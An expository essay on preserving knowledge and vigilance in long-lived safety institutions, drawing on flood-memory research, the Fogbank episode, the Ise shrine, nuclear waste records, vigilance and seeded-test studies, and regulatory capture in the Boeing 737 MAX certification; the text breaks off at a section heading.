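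A better arrangement would guarantee money for the duty without guaranteeing it to any particular organization. A fund could pay for inspections and repairs at a site, with the amount rising with costs. Outside auditors would test whether the guards were doing the work. If the guards failed, the fund's trustees could give the job and the money to someone else, but could not spend the money on anything else. Research, new offices and other extras could go through a yearly budget, where politicians can question them.

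This only works if another organization could take over. At a remote site with unusual equipment, the only people who know how to run it may be the ones the auditors want to replace.

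## Keeping knowledge alive after its holders are gone

Even if nobody replaces those people, they will eventually retire. An institution can lose what they know in three ways. It can lose its records, such as a map showing where a drainage pipe runs. It can keep the map but lose the skill to repair the pipe. Or it can keep both but have nobody who thinks the pipe matters enough to check it. More copies of the map would help only with the first problem.

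Floods provide some of the best evidence of how long people keep taking a danger seriously, because where people choose to build shows what they think of the risk.

### Where villagers built after a flood

Fanta, Šálek and Sklenicka (2019), in *How long do floods throughout the millennium remain in the collective memory?*, studied whether Czech communities built in safer places after a catastrophe, and for how long. They chose seven extreme floods between 1118 and 1845 on the Vltava, the river that runs through Prague. They collected the locations and founding dates of 1,293 towns and villages established over about nine centuries. For each flood, they compared the settlements founded in the 25 years before it with those founded in the first and second 25-year periods after it. Their main measure was a settlement's height above the normal water level of the nearest stream or river.

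In the first generation after a flood, people founded settlements higher above the water than before. In the second, the height returned to about its earlier level, and it did not change significantly in the third or fourth. Fanta and colleagues conclude that a flood influences where people build only while eyewitnesses are still alive. If they are right, the extra caution had worn off each time before the next extreme flood, because the seven floods were at least 61 years apart.

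Whether memory explains the pattern is less certain. The researchers treated the rest of the Czech Republic as a control area, but settlement heights rose even more there than near the Vltava. They think this is because many of the floods also hit other rivers, which is plausible but leaves the study without a region that clearly escaped the floods. Their second measure was the share of new settlements inside the zone that a once-in-a-century flood would cover. It was available for only 252 settlements and overall did not differ significantly before and after floods.

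The researchers also suggest that later generations may instead have remembered the floods and accepted the risk. A village needs water every day, while an extreme flood comes once in several generations. A village's location can't show whether its founders had forgotten the floods or chosen to accept the risk, but their houses might, because people who knew the risk would have had reason to raise their floors or store grain upstairs.

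However, the typical height of settlements founded near the Vltava in the 50 years after a flood rose over the centuries, especially after the flood of 1501. People may have passed down some knowledge of the floods, or they may have been moving into hillier country, where most building sites are well above the nearest stream. The trend rests on only seven points, one for each flood, but it is still a reason to doubt the researchers' conclusion that it is a myth that generations hand down such knowledge.

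The right remedy depends on which explanation is correct. A reminder helps people who have forgotten a flood, but people who know the risk and need the water would benefit more from a well on higher ground.

### What a marker can do

Villagers may also have known that they should build higher without knowing how high. Fanta and colleagues note that systematic recording of flood zones mostly began in the twentieth century. Without such records, a marker can show where the water reached.

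Hundreds of stones along Japan's northeastern coast commemorate past tsunamis or warn of future ones. The best known is in Aneyoshi, a hamlet that tsunamis destroyed in 1896 and 1933. The survivors moved uphill and put up a stone with an instruction not to build homes below it. Later residents obeyed, and the tsunami of March 2011 stopped short of the stone. Elsewhere, people built homes below the old stones as towns grew and residents came to trust their seawalls. The 2011 tsunami destroyed many of those homes.

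The Aneyoshi stone marks the line below which no one should build, so anyone can see whether a house breaks the rule. Other stones give more general advice, such as to run to higher ground after an earthquake, an example from *Remembering the Past in the Future* (2025), a report by the intergovernmental Nuclear Energy Agency on how to keep later generations aware of buried waste. But the people of Aneyoshi might have stayed uphill without a stone, because the village was tiny and had room to build there, and tsunamis had destroyed it twice in 37 years.

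Some European floods of the 1340s look like a better test. In *Cascading continental-scale floods across Europe in 1342–1343*, Kiss, Viglione and colleagues (2026) used more than 1,000 entries from historical sources to identify 16 major floods between late 1341 and 1343. Four were of a size expected only once in 500 to 1,000 years. Only one of the 16, the Magdalena flood of July 1342, stayed in public memory. It was also the first flood in the German lands for which towns put up many flood marks and plaques. In Prague, a flood in February 1342 swept away a 170-year-old stone bridge, but nobody put up a mark.

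Kiss and colleagues suggest in their 2026 study that people may have remembered the Magdalena flood because they had carved it in stone, but they don't establish this, and they suggest other possible reasons. Chroniclers may have exaggerated a single dramatic catastrophe, and people may have seen the later floods as a continuation of it. The Magdalena flood was probably also the largest, so people may have both marked it and remembered it because of its size. To support the general claim that markers shape memory, Kiss and colleagues cite Fanta and colleagues, among others, but Fanta and colleagues had explicitly left the question of how people passed on flood memory to future researchers.

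Prague did keep a lesson from its February flood in the design of the replacement bridge, now called the Charles Bridge. Its builders gave it higher and broader arches and sharply pointed piers to break up ice. These features help protect the bridge whether or not anyone remembers the flood. But an engineer who didn't know why the arches were so high might see no harm in building lower ones on the next bridge.

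Nuclear waste markers have to be understood by people who may not share a language with their makers. In the 1980s and 1990s, the US Department of Energy consulted experts on how to mark waste sites. It chose a design based on ancient ruins, which it took as proof that monuments can convey a warning for thousands of years. The anthropologist Rosemary Joyce argues that archaeologists' understanding of these ruins contradicts the experts' assumptions. Relying on surviving ruins also introduces survivorship bias, because it leaves out the monuments that vanished.

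A student designed a marker to stand beside the mounds that will cover a waste site at Dessel, Belgium, and tested it in virtual reality on 12 volunteers who didn't know what the mounds contained. Most understood that it would be better to leave the mounds alone. This is encouraging, but people in the year 3000 may not interpret the marker the way today's volunteers did.

### Relearning how to make Fogbank

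Surviving records are sometimes not enough to do the job. Fogbank is a classified material used in some American nuclear warheads. A plant in Tennessee made it in the 1980s, and most of the production facilities were later dismantled. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency that maintains the warheads, needed more of it to refurbish the W76, a warhead carried by submarines. According to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), NNSA had kept few records of the process, and almost all the staff who knew how to make Fogbank had retired or left.

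The agency recognized the danger and made a sensible plan. It would build a new factory early enough to leave two years for practice, use a surviving pilot plant to relearn the process in the meantime, and develop a substitute in case Fogbank proved too difficult. But the factory opened about a year late, which halved the time for practice. The pilot plant ran out of money in 2003 because the agency had moved funds to more urgent programs, and it got more only in 2004. The agency also put off work on the substitute until 2007, partly because it had made Fogbank before and was confident it could do so again. Its own review of another warhead program warned that this kind of assumption is often wrong.

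In March 2007 the agency discovered problems with its final batches. An emergency effort to fix them in time failed, and the first refurbished warhead came a year late. The trouble cost $69 million: $22 million to solve the production problems, $23 million for the substitute and $24 million to keep the warhead assembly plant ready during the delay.

In a reply reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), the agency denied ever losing the recipe for Fogbank, though it admitted that the work was harder because experienced staff had left. Yet Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile* notes that Los Alamos, one of the agency's laboratories, published an article that year titled "Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained".

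The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* summarizes that article and shows how both accounts could be partly true. Staff reconstructed the process from historical records, and the new factory produced purer Fogbank than the original. But the warhead needed an impurity in the original to work as intended, so staff had to change the process to put it back. The agency may well have had a recipe, but following it in a modern factory did not reproduce the original material.

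Sociologists call what people know how to do but have not put into words tacit knowledge. In 1995 Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued, partly from interviews with American weapons designers, that designing nuclear weapons depends heavily on such knowledge. They suggested that if a generation passed without anyone designing them, the world might partly "uninvent" the bomb, and later designers would have to reinvent much of it. They pointed out that the Soviet Union and Britain each took longer to build a first bomb than the United States had, although Soviet spies had obtained detailed information about the American design and British scientists had worked at Los Alamos. Both countries also had fewer resources, so missing skill was probably only part of the reason.

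Fogbank is an imperfect example of this argument. The original workers may never have known that the impurity mattered, in which case interviewing them before they retired would not have revealed it. But if they had kept making Fogbank with the same ingredients and equipment, they would have continued to get it right without knowing why. Continuous practice can therefore preserve details that nobody knows to write down. If an institution has to stop a process, it should at least keep samples of the ingredients and the product for later workers to compare with their own.

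The loss was also temporary. Recovering the skill was expensive, but by 2008, about eight years after the decision to restart production, the agency was making usable Fogbank again. The old warheads remained in service during the delay, whereas people behind a failing dike might not have eight years to relearn how to repair it.

### Rebuilding the Ise shrine

The Ise shrine in Japan keeps carpentry skills alive by using them regularly. Since 690, carpenters have rebuilt its main buildings about every 20 years on an empty plot beside the old ones, most recently in 2013. The next rebuilding is due in 2033. An apprentice who starts at 20 can do skilled work at 40 and direct others at 60. The old buildings stand until the new ones are ready, so the carpenters have a full-size example to check their work against.

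A 20-year cycle would not be enough by itself to preserve knowledge. The Fogbank team lost most of its experienced people in little more than a decade because production stopped and they retired or moved on. At Ise, carpenters have work between rebuildings because the preparations for each one take about eight years and the shrine's more than a hundred smaller sanctuaries also need carpenters.

Even at Ise, the rebuilding of the main sanctuaries stopped for more than 120 years during the civil wars of the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries. No carpenter could have worked both before and after the gap, yet the shrine resumed the practice. Japan still had many people who built in wood, which must have helped, but an institution that depends on a rarer skill could not count on finding people who have it.

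A simple model shows how often an institution would have to practice a rare task to keep an unbroken chain of experience. Suppose *n* people take part in each session, and each has a chance *q* of leaving in any year. After *t* years, the chance that at least one of them remains is 1 − [1 − (1 − *q*)^*t*]^*n*. The table uses a 10% chance of leaving each year. The last column gives the chance that, over 300 years, every session includes at least one person from the previous session.

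| Years between sessions | People taking part | Someone from last time is still there | Chain unbroken for 300 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 73% | 1% |
| 10 | 10 | 99% | 66% |
| 5 | 10 | over 99.9% | 99% |
| 5 | 3 | 93% | 1% |

With ten people, practicing every five years instead of every 20 makes an unbroken chain very likely. With only three, even five years is too long. The model is optimistic because it assumes that people leave independently and that one person's memory is enough. If a program closes, as Fogbank production did, everyone may leave at once.

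### The Nuclear Energy Agency's toolbox

Agencies that bury radioactive waste have to plan for much longer periods. From 2011 to 2018, the Nuclear Energy Agency ran a project with 21 organizations from 14 countries on this problem. Its conclusions appear in *Preservation of Records, Knowledge and Memory (RK&M) Across Generations* (2019).

The main danger of forgetting a sealed repository is that someone might drill into it by accident. Earlier planners mostly tried to scare people away, for example with a landscape of giant stone thorns. The NEA project instead aimed to give later generations enough information to make their own decisions, including whether to remove the waste.

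The project compiled 35 mechanisms for doing this and sorted them into nine groups. The last column of the table matches each group with one of the three losses described at the start of this section. That matching is an interpretation, not part of the NEA's scheme.

| Group | Examples | What it mainly protects |
|---|---|---|
| Dedicated record sets and summary files | Key information file, set of essential records | Records |
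| Memory institutions | Archives, libraries, museums | Records |
| Markers | Monuments, buried markers | The sense that the site matters |
| Time capsules | Visible or hidden containers | Records |
| Culture, education and art | Local history societies, new uses for the site | The sense that the site matters |
| Knowledge management | Identifying knowledge at risk, tools for retaining it | Skill |
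| Oversight provisions | Monitoring, land-use control, clear responsibilities | The sense that the site matters |
| International mechanisms | Shared standards, inventories and archives | Records |
| Regulatory framework | National laws, safeguards | The sense that the site matters |

Only one of the nine groups is mainly about skill, although training also appears under education. This makes sense for a sealed repository, which should need no repairs. The Giant Mine has pumps and cooling tubes, so the people running it would need to put much more effort into skill.

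The project developed two of the mechanisms. The key information file is a document of about 40 pages, written for readers without special knowledge and kept in many places. The set of essential records is a larger selection that should let people understand how the repository works and how well it is performing. Selection matters because too many records can be nearly as bad as too few. *Raiders of the Lost Archive* (Coggeshall, 2020) describes a Denver vault with hundreds of boxes of notebooks, reports and welding procedures from a plant that made the plutonium cores of nuclear weapons, more than most new employees could read before starting work.

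The NEA found no single mechanism that would work over every period, so it recommends combining several that differ in their materials, locations and keepers, and that refer to one another. If each of five copies of a file has an independent 50% chance of surviving, the chance that at least one survives is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%. But extra digital copies don't help if they are all in a format nobody can open. Sweden requires the operator of a repository to archive its information in at least two places, which protects against a fire but not against one government closing both archives.

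Forgetting a repository might be safer than preserving knowledge of it, because a marker or a famous archive could attract the curious. Finnish experts have also worried that people might misread markers and come to harm. The NEA answers that nobody can make a society forget, and that forgetting would not prevent accidental drilling. This is reasonable, but nobody knows which risk is greater, and none of these methods has yet protected a repository for even a century.

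The 2025 report shows that countries have been slow to use the toolbox. It describes a 2022 workshop for about 85 specialists, held by the NEA's expert group on awareness. Finland, which is close to opening Onkalo, had no detailed plan for preserving knowledge about it. Finnish experts told the historian Petri Paju that this was important but less urgent than other subjects, since the repository won't close until about 2100. The NEA recommends starting early. Fogbank supports this advice, because by the time an institution needs its records, the people who could have filled the gaps may have left.

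Files that an institution writes early can also become useless. In June 2026, about 20 members of the NEA's expert group took part in a workshop on the key information file. *Futures Workshop on Nuclear Waste* (Holtorf, 2026) reports that one participant thought a file designed today would be entirely meaningless when a repository closes in a century or more, and that its value lay in what people learned by designing it.

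That is one person's opinion, but it suggests a better way to use the file. If each generation had to rewrite it, each would include people who had worked out what the site contains and why it matters, much as each rebuilding at Ise trains new carpenters. An editor may cut a detail that seems pointless, as the impurity in Fogbank might have seemed, so the institution should also keep every earlier version.

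### What a new institution could do

A new safety body should start by recording the reason for each rule while the people who made it are still available. A useful entry would describe the danger the rule prevents, the supporting evidence, the rejected alternatives, and what would justify changing the rule. It should also list the things nobody fully understands, such as an ingredient that has always come from the same supplier. Later staff can then drop obsolete rules without accidentally dropping ones that still protect them.

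The next step is to list and rehearse the tasks that come up less than once every few years, such as replacing a main pump or sealing a shaft. A small-scale version is often enough. Staff at the Fogbank pilot plant learned that certain techniques greatly affected the quality of the material, but they did less of this work than planned because the money had gone elsewhere. Rehearsals are easy to postpone in any given year, so their budget needs protection.

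For more frequent tasks, new staff can learn by working alongside the people they will replace. If employees stay for 20 years on average and each overlaps with a successor for one year, the overlap costs about 5% of the salary bill. One year is long enough for the newcomer to see every seasonal task once. A second year, for about another 5%, would let them do each task under supervision.

Finally, the institution should test whether newcomers can use its records. It could ask someone who has never done a task to carry it out from the written instructions, while an experienced colleague watches and steps in only to prevent accidents. Whenever the newcomer gets stuck, the colleague writes down what was missing, and the two of them correct the instructions afterward. Another newcomer then tries the new version. This has to happen before the experienced staff leave, because afterward there may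 be no one who knows what is missing.

Some of the newcomers should come from outside the organization. If these outsiders can run the site from its records, a fund's trustees could replace guards who have stopped doing their job. But a person who does well in a test may still stop checking the instruments after ten years of normal readings.

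## Keeping watchers alert when nothing happens

Watching for something that almost never happens is hard even for trained, motivated people. During the Second World War, British air force radar operators on long flights over the Bay of Biscay missed more German submarines the longer they watched. According to the National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*, the air force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem.

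In experiments published in 1948, Mackworth had volunteers watch a pointer move around a blank clock face, one step a second. They had to report when it jumped two steps, which happened about 12 times each half hour. Their accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour, then declined more slowly for the rest of the two-hour session. Shalev reports in *Mackworth’s clock is still ticking* that a 30-minute break fully restored it. Telling volunteers to be on high alert at certain times made no difference. A phone call urging them to try harder helped, but *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of research, attributes the improvement to the interruption. Feedback on performance also helped.

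Psychologists still disagree about the cause. People may become less able to tell a signal from the background, or they may want more proof before reporting one. They may also stop looking for a while.

In real jobs, the decline can be small at first. CASRA (2018), a Swiss center for security research, describes a study of airport screeners whose performance began to fall after ten minutes when the workload was high. Their detection rate dropped by 2% at first, then fell faster as the shift went on. European rules limit screeners to 20 minutes at a time examining X-ray images, although *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* notes that little is known about how performance changes over time.

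### Why people miss rare things

Short shifts deal with fatigue, but watchers can also miss a danger because it is rare. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner tested this effect by asking volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images that resembled X-rayed bags. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when one image in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

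A searcher can miss a target because it is hard to see, or because the searcher wants strong evidence before reporting anything. Suppose the searcher's impression of how suspicious each image is can be scored as a number. The scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and their mean is 0 for harmless images and 2.5 for images with a target. The searcher reports any image that scores above a threshold *k*. The chance of missing a target is then Φ(*k* − 2.5), and the chance of a false alarm on a harmless image is 1 − Φ(*k*), where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution.

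Raising the searcher's threshold from 1 to 2 increases missed targets from 7% to 31% and reduces false alarms on harmless images from 16% to 2%, without changing how well the searcher can see.

Rarity seems to work mainly by raising this threshold. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to report them, but their ability to tell targets from other items did not reliably change. This reluctance is often reasonable. If one bag in 1,000 contains a weapon, a screener who clears every bag is right 99.9% of the time, but missing a weapon is far worse than searching a bag unnecessarily.

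The laboratory figures may exaggerate the problem. The effect was larger when people learned after every image whether they had been right, and real guards seldom get such feedback. Smaller studies also tended to find larger effects, which may mean that journals were less likely to publish weak results.

Training does not seem to protect people. Caruso and colleagues found no significant difference between professionals and novices. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 100 old mammograms, half of them showing cancer, into the normal work of 14 radiologists at a clinic over nine months. The radiologists missed 15 of the 50 cancers, or 30%. Six of them later read the same 100 cases in a laboratory and missed 12% on average. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that the clinic had missed.

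Besides the difference in rarity, the radiologists knew that the laboratory cases were part of a study. Evans and colleagues argue that this should have made them less careful in the laboratory, since no patient's treatment depended on their answers.

People can also be good at finding common dangers but bad at finding rare ones in the same job. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game with 78 kinds of illegal item. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. An inspector could therefore have an excellent overall detection rate while usually missing the rarest and most serious fault.

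### Planting threats on purpose

One remedy is to make dangers seem less rare by faking some. Schwaninger and Wales, in *One year later*, trace the idea at least to 1964, when the psychologist Donald Broadbent noted that people had often suggested mixing artificial signals with real ones for radar monitors and factory inspectors. A seeded test is a fake threat or fault planted among real cases to see whether the watchers catch it.

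Many airports use a system called threat image projection, which inserts pictures of guns or bombs into X-ray images of real bags. When a screener flags one, the system reveals that the picture was fake. The results measure how well each screener spots such items in X-ray images. In four years of data from one European airport, these results also predicted how well screeners did when testers tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint.

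Planted targets can improve detection as well as measure it, but apparently only for threats like the planted ones. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked students to look for a rare letter T among Ls. Planting extra Ts helped them find more of the real ones. In another experiment, students looked for both T and O. When all the planted targets were the same letter, the students got no better at finding the other. Eye tracking suggested that planting drew their eyes toward shapes like the planted ones, without making them search more of the display.

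There may also be cheaper or better methods. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that bursts of frequent targets increased both detections and false alarms in earlier experiments, though Becker and colleagues saw no such increase. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting cases did not lead to more cancers being detected than having two people read every scan.

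Screeners can do well on planted images by learning to recognize the fakes. Some of the images look artificial, so Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger studied in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* whether this undermines the test. Brian Shackel also found a way around Mackworth's clock in a 1952 study of sleep deprivation, in which his performance didn't decline at all over several nights without sleep. According to Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat The Mackworth Clock*, Shackel later explained that he had paced the room counting the clock's clicks instead of watching the pointer, then checked whether it had gone further than his count.

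Covert testers who carry fake weapons through a checkpoint test the machines and procedures as well as the staff. In 2015, the inspector general of the US Department of Homeland Security reported that its testers had found failures in all three, with consistent results at every airport. News reports said the testers had succeeded in 67 of 70 attempts.

The Transportation Security Administration, which runs the checkpoints, also tests its own screeners. GAO reported that, judging by an independent contractor's tests, the in-house results probably overstated how well screeners performed. Staff may recognize a tester who works at the same airport, or hear that a test is coming. In 2019 GAO recommended that the agency look into what might be affecting the secrecy of its tests, according to HSToday.

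Mock attacks test whether guards can stop an armed team. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission must stage them at each nuclear power plant at least once every three years. Plants know the dates in advance, partly so that other guards can protect the site during the exercise. In 2003, congressional auditors found that some plants had added guards or barriers for the exercises, so the results were a poor guide to their usual security.

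The Department of Energy's inspector general found that some of the defenders at Y-12, a weapons plant in Tennessee, had seen simulations of the planned attacks before a 2003 exercise. In July 2012, three peace activists, one of them 82, cut through the plant's fences and reached the building that stores highly enriched uranium. A camera covering that part of the fence had been broken for months, and guards were used to false alarms.

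Unannounced drills show how staff respond on an ordinary day, whether they know whom to call, and whether the equipment works. Managers can spoil a drill by tipping people off or by choosing a well-staffed shift. Drills can also cause accidents. In January 2018, a supervisor at Hawaii's emergency agency played a recorded warning of a missile attack to test the incoming shift. One employee believed it and sent an alert to phones across the state, and the agency took 38 minutes to send a correction. The drill did reveal that the agency had no message ready for canceling a false alert, which was a serious fault.

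### What a run of passed tests proves

Suppose watchers miss a share *m* of threats, and they pass *n* independent seeded tests without a miss. The chance of such a run is (1 − *m*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on the miss rate is the value of *m* that would make this chance only 5%:

(1 − *m*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *m*) ≈ −3. For small *m*, ln(1 − *m*) is close to −*m*, so the bound is about 3/*n*. The table gives the exact values, rounded.

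| Tests passed without a miss | 95% upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If an airport's screeners catch all of 300 planted threats, the airport can be fairly confident that they miss fewer than 1% of threats like those. With one miss, it would need about 470 tests to be equally confident.

Planting 300 images is much easier than staging 300 mock attacks. Even with three attacks at each inspection, and an inspection every three years, a nuclear plant would need 300 years to stage them all. By then its guards, weapons and layout would have changed many times, so the early results would reveal little about its current defenses.

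The bound can be badly wrong if the tests are unrepresentative. If one real threat in five is of a kind that testers never plant, and screeners miss half of those, they will miss at least 10% of all threats despite passing 300 tests. Or if screeners recognize half the planted images as fakes, only 150 of the tests are informative, and the bound is 2% rather than the 1% the testers believe.

A good average can also hide a weak screener. If each screener takes ten tests, someone who misses 20% of threats has about an 11% chance of passing all ten.

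Testers should record how well the staff performed as well as whether they passed, just as the juries at the Trial of the Pyx should have recorded the weight of each batch. If guards have ten minutes to respond and their time rises from four minutes to nine over several years, they will pass every test while getting steadily worse.

### Learning from near misses

Testers can plant only the dangers they think of, but near misses can reveal others. On December 1, 1974, a TWA crew approaching Dulles airport near Washington misunderstood an instruction, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made a similar mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

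The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting program the next year, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to an agency that could suspend their licenses. In 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over collecting the reports, and the program became the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA's staff can call a pilot for details before they remove the names, and they send out warnings about hazards they find. The FAA generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report within ten days, though not for crimes or accidents.

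Because reporting is voluntary, the number of reports does not measure how often something happens. Fifty reports of a confusing runway sign could reflect 50 mistakes or 5,000, but they are enough to show that the sign needs replacing.

A small waste site would have trouble copying this system. If only six people work there, everyone will know who reported a near miss. A system shared by many sites would collect more reports and make it easier to protect the people who send them.

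### High-reliability organizations and Sagan's objection

In the 1980s, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power plant to learn how organizations doing such dangerous work had so few serious accidents. They called these high-reliability organizations. Staff there paid close attention to small failures and trained constantly. In an emergency, whoever knew most about the problem made the decisions, regardless of rank.

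A sailor on the carrier *Carl Vinson* once reported losing a tool on the flight deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. Commanders diverted airborne planes to bases on land until the crew found the tool. The next day they praised the sailor at a ceremony, which made it easier for others to admit mistakes.

These practices seem sensible, but the evidence that they prevent accidents is limited. The researchers chose organizations with good records and did not compare them with similar organizations with bad ones. Aircraft carriers, like airlines, also get far more practice and feedback than a waste site does.

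The political scientist Scott Sagan raised a deeper objection in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He found many near misses in the records of US nuclear forces, which had looked highly reliable because they had never had an accidental nuclear war or an accidental nuclear explosion. On October 28, 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, radar operators in New Jersey reported a missile flying from Cuba toward Florida. They had been running a test tape that simulated such an attack when a satellite came over the horizon, and they confused the two. Officers learned the report was false only when nothing exploded.

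Sagan argued that politics and secrecy often prevent organizations from learning from such events. People who expect blame don't report their mistakes, and commanders prefer explanations that protect their reputations. Secrecy then keeps other units from hearing what went wrong. A later incident supports his argument. In November 1979, simulated attack data again got into a live US warning system, making it look for several minutes as if the Soviet Union had launched a massive strike.

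La Porte and Gene Rochlin replied in 1994 that they had never claimed good organization could prevent every accident. They had described how some organizations achieved unusually good records under demanding conditions that few others met. This is a fair defense of their research, but it gives a designer less to rely on. It also makes the theory hard to test, because after an accident anyone can say that the organization had not met the conditions.

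The Aviation Safety Reporting System is a better answer to Sagan because it reduces both fear of blame and secrecy. His objection is therefore strongest against organizations that work in secret and investigate themselves. Nuclear guards need some secrecy, but outsiders with security clearances could collect their reports and check whether the same kind of near miss keeps happening after an investigation.

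### Warning signs before a disaster

Outsiders can look for several signs of declining vigilance without waiting for an accident. The sign with the strongest evidence is overdue inspections. In 2012 David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson reported that workplaces California regulators had picked at random for safety inspections had 9.4% fewer injuries afterward than similar workplaces that had not been picked. This is good evidence that skipping inspections leads to more injuries, but the study covered ordinary injuries, so it doesn't prove that an overdue inspection predicts a catastrophe.

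In a 1995 experiment, James Bliss and colleagues found that most people responded to alarms about as often as the alarms were true. If nine alarms in ten are false, staff may ignore most of them or switch them off. After the *Deepwater Horizon* oil rig exploded in 2010, killing 11 people, its chief electronics technician testified that the general alarm had been set not to sound automatically, because managers didn't want false alarms to wake the crew.

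The evidence for the other signs comes mainly from individual cases, many of which people examined only after something had gone wrong.

| Warning sign | What an outsider can check | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections are overdue | When each inspection was due and when someone did it | Fairly strong for ordinary injuries, from the California study |
| Alarms are disabled or broken | Whether each alarm works, and how long repairs take | Moderate, from experiments on false alarms and cases such as Y-12 |
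| Staff always pass their tests | Whether outside testers get the same results | Moderate, from the conflicting results at US airports |
| Waivers are renewed without review | Whether each renewal cites new evidence | Weak, from cases such as NASA's repeated waivers of an O-ring launch restriction before Challenger |
| Near-miss reports dry up | Whether physical damage has fallen as well | Weak, because there may simply be fewer problems |

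Managers who know which signs outsiders look for can hide some of them, for example by signing off an inspection that nobody carried out. An outsider should therefore read the records and also open a sample of the wells and set off some of the alarms. The managers may not want to allow this, especially if they also decide whether to rehire the outsider next year.

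## Keeping overseers independent and their rules open to revision

Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan changed this for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random. They assigned auditors to plants, paid them from a central fund and sent other inspectors to repeat some of the measurements. Under the old system, many auditors reported readings just below the legal limit when the pollution was above it. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the limit, and the plants polluted less. The researchers made several changes at once, so it isn't clear which one mattered most.

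The old system could fail without bribery, because an auditor who reported too many violations could expect less work the next year. Regulatory capture, in which a regulator serves the interests of those it regulates, can develop in similarly ordinary ways.

Shared expertise can make overseers less independent. Most people who understand an airliner or a reactor well enough to judge it have worked for the companies that build them, and regulators depend on those companies for data. An inspector who learned the same methods as the engineers may also miss the same problems.

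Job moves from regulators to industry can matter too, though the evidence is mixed. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that US patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. But Ed deHaan and colleagues found that lawyers at the US financial regulator who later left for private law firms had generally been tougher in their cases, perhaps to show their skill. Banning such moves could also leave a regulator with nobody who understands the industry.

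Regulators can also hand part of the inspection to the companies themselves, as the FAA did with Boeing.

### Boeing's staff and the 737 MAX

In 2011 Boeing decided to put larger engines on the 737, a model first certified in 1967, to compete with Airbus's new A320neo. The engines changed how the plane handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS acted on readings from only one of the plane's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle between the wings and the oncoming air.

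Boeing employees did much of the FAA's safety checking. Boeing paid these authorized representatives, but they were supposed to act for the FAA. The FAA had used company staff in this way for decades, and in 2005 it gave manufacturers more authority over the work. By 2016 the agency had delegated 87% of the MAX's certification to Boeing, according to Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*. The FAA's acting head told senators in 2019 that without delegation, the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion.

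The 2020 *Final Committee Report* by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure describes four cases in which these representatives failed to act for the FAA. In one case, a Boeing test pilot in a 2012 simulator session took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation and called the result catastrophic. Federal guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. Four representatives knew about the test, but the investigators found no evidence that any of them told the FAA.

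In 2013 a representative agreed to a plan to avoid presenting MCAS as a new function, because Boeing feared that a new function would mean more certification work and pilot training. Another raised concerns inside Boeing in 2016 about faulty sensor data and repeated MCAS activations, but did not pass them on to the FAA. A third knew that Boeing was delivering planes on which the warning for disagreeing sensors didn't work. Not all of this broke FAA rules. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who responded said they felt undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it.

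On October 29, 2018, a faulty sensor caused MCAS, an automated flight-control system, to push down the nose of a Lion Air 737 MAX more than 20 times. The plane crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. The FAA reminded pilots how to respond and let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, even after the agency's own analysis that December estimated that without one there could be as many as 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. On March 10, 2019, before the fix was ready, another faulty reading triggered MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines jet, and 157 people died.

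The House investigators also found that FAA managers had overruled their own engineers and sided with Boeing, for example over lightning protection on another plane, the 787. In a 2019 letter, the committee's leaders described a similar dispute about the MAX, over whether debris from a failed engine could cut the rudder cables. Neither dispute involved MCAS, so they are evidence of Boeing's influence over the FAA but not of what caused the crashes.

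The FAA had known for years that delegation could go wrong. In 2015 it settled 13 enforcement investigations of Boeing. The investigations had found that some employees who were supposed to represent the FAA were representing the company. Boeing paid $12 million and risked another $24 million if it broke the agreement. Its gross profits over roughly the period of the violations were more than $80 billion.

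### Capture or ignorance

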